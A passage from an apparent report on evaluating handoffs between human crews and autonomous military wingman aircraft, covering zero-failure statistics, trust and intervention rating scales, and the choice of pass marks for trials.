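When testers average handoff scores, a design that sometimes loses an aircraft can rank above one that scores 90 every time and never loses an aircraft. Changing the weights only changes how many good handoffs it takes to offset a fatal one. Testers should report serious errors separately, with a description of each, before averaging the scores.

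### No failures in 96 handoffs

Suppose every crew handles all eight of its events correctly. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher, because a crew that fails occasionally can get through eight events by luck. The upper 95 percent bound is the highest failure rate, p, at which there would still be no failures 5 percent of the time.

If the handoffs are independent, the chance of no failures in 96 is (1 − p)⁹⁶, so:

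(1 − p)⁹⁶ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/96) ≈ 3.1 percent

The "rule of three" shortcut gives nearly the same answer, 3/96 ≈ 3.1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30.

The 96 handoffs are not really independent, because the same crew performed eight of them. A crew that understands the display well will tend to succeed every time, so its eighth success adds less information than a first success by a new crew. The intraclass correlation expresses this on a scale from 0, when results from one crew are no more alike than results from different crews, to 1, when they are identical. If it is 0.2, the calculation has three steps:

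1. Find the design effect, the factor by which repeated testing of the same crews shrinks the useful sample: 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4.
2. Divide the number of handoffs by it: 96 / 2.4 = 40.
3. Apply the rule of three: 3/40 = 7.5 percent. The exact formula gives 7.2 percent.

The 0.2 is an assumption, because testers can't estimate how failures cluster within crews from a trial without failures. They have to use a figure from similar trials or try several. At 0.5 the bound is about 13 percent, and at 1 the trial gives only as much information as twelve independent handoffs.

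Twelve is also the sample for any single kind of event, such as a force fight while the launcher is moving, which each crew meets once. With so few trials, the rule of three is too rough, and the exact formula gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22 percent

Even after a flawless trial, therefore, more than one crew in five could still fail at the most dangerous kind of handoff. Pooling all eight kinds lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but this assumes that success at an easy request is evidence of success in a force fight. The decoys don't belong in the total either. Counting all 384 transfers would bring the bound below 1 percent, but mostly because of transfers with nothing wrong in them.

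An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the likely rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. For instance, in a trial whose pooled bound is 3 percent, averaging the bounds for the eight kinds of event gives 22 percent. Comparing two designs by their bounds can also mislead, because if neither has failed, the one with more tests will look safer.

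In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the results with what experts already knew. This requires an honest starting estimate. After 96 independent successes, two common and supposedly neutral ones give different average failure rates, about 1.0 and 0.5 percent. For handoffs, a starting estimate based on earlier simulator trials would be better than either, provided the testers publish their choice.

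### Scales from military testers

Researchers who work for the U.S. military have published several rating scales that a test team could borrow. These measure trust, cohesion or the need for intervention, but none directly measures the quality of a handoff.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is the most developed measure. Operators rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four are about how well they understand the system, including its limitations, and five are about how well it performs. In 2020, Wojton, Porter and colleagues found the same two-part structure in military-affiliated and civilian samples, and the scores predicted related attitudes.

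TOAST was less successful at predicting behaviour. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), 294 people recruited online sorted bullets from empty casings with help from software that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. Trust fell after people used the less accurate software, so the scale did register bad performance. But the final scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how sharply people's choices between the software and manual sorting changed as the penalty for mistakes rose. In a sample of that size, this rules out anything more than a weak relationship. The test was narrow, because it measured sensitivity to the penalty and not overall use of the software, and the participants were playing for bonuses of 50 cents. Still, a programme shouldn't use a good TOAST score as evidence that crews will take over when they should.

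The Pilot Intervention Rating Scale is closer to the subject. Joslin, a former military test pilot, proposed it in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). It scores each intervention from 1 to 6 according to what the pilot prevented:

- 1 or 2: an inconvenience with no effect on safety.
- 3 or 4: minor damage or injury.
- 5 or 6: major damage, serious injury or death.

The even number in each pair means the pilot had to improvise or adapt a procedure. The scores would show how serious each takeover was, information that most published flight trials leave out. Defense Acquisition Magazine adds that evaluators must also check whether each intervention was appropriate.

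Joslin's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale* tests the scale on voluntary reports to a US aviation safety database. A keyword search found 139 reports, and Joslin read them to remove irrelevant ones. Slowing an aircraft that had broken a speed limit scored 1, while correcting one that was about to miss the runway scored 5. Nobody had verified the reports, and they described airline-style automation more than AI.

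The scores depend on how evaluators define a critical phase of flight, although Joslin presents them as objective. Any intervention during a critical phase automatically receives the top level. Joslin counts takeoff, departure, approach and landing as critical, and the U.S. Air Force also includes the handoff between an MQ-9's launch and mission crews. The same small correction during that handoff could therefore score 1 under Joslin's definition and 5 under the Air Force's. Two evaluators should score every intervention separately and publish how often they agree. They should avoid averaging the scores, because the steps on such scales are not equal, and a 6 is not twice as bad as a 3.

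The scale also has a more serious gap, which it shares with miles per disengagement. If a crew never notices that a wingman has stopped steering, there is no intervention to rate.

Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory have developed a scale that measures cohesion across a whole team of people and autonomous systems. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues had teams operate a simulated robotic vehicle on a gunnery range and concluded that neither performance ratings nor self-reports alone fully captured trust within the team. This is a good reason to use questionnaires to explain behavior recorded in the logs, such as why a crew waited so long to intervene.

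### Whether to set a pass mark

Agreeing on a pass mark before a trial stops a programme from declaring a bad result acceptable afterwards. It also gives designers a definite goal. The requirement could be modest, for example that at least eleven of twelve crews can name who is steering each wingman when an event ends.

A stricter pass mark is hard to justify statistically. If a programme demands no failures in 96 independent handoffs, a system with a true failure rate of 1 percent will pass only 38 percent of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, testers would need 299 handoffs without a failure, or about 718 (90 crews at eight handoffs each) if results within a crew correlate at 0.2. A pass mark also rewards a programme for scripting easy events, and people may keep citing the number after they have forgotten how artificial the trial was.

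A workable compromise is to treat a few errors as unacceptable however rarely they occur. In the example trial, these would include ordering a launch without a valid approval and letting a wingman come within 3 miles of another aircraft without noticing. One such error would require an investigation, a correction and a new trial of that event with fresh crews, even though it would not prove that the failure rate is high. For other errors, the programme can publish the number of failures and the upper bound for each kind of event. The commander who has to accept the risk can then see that "no failures" in a force fight was based on twelve attempts.
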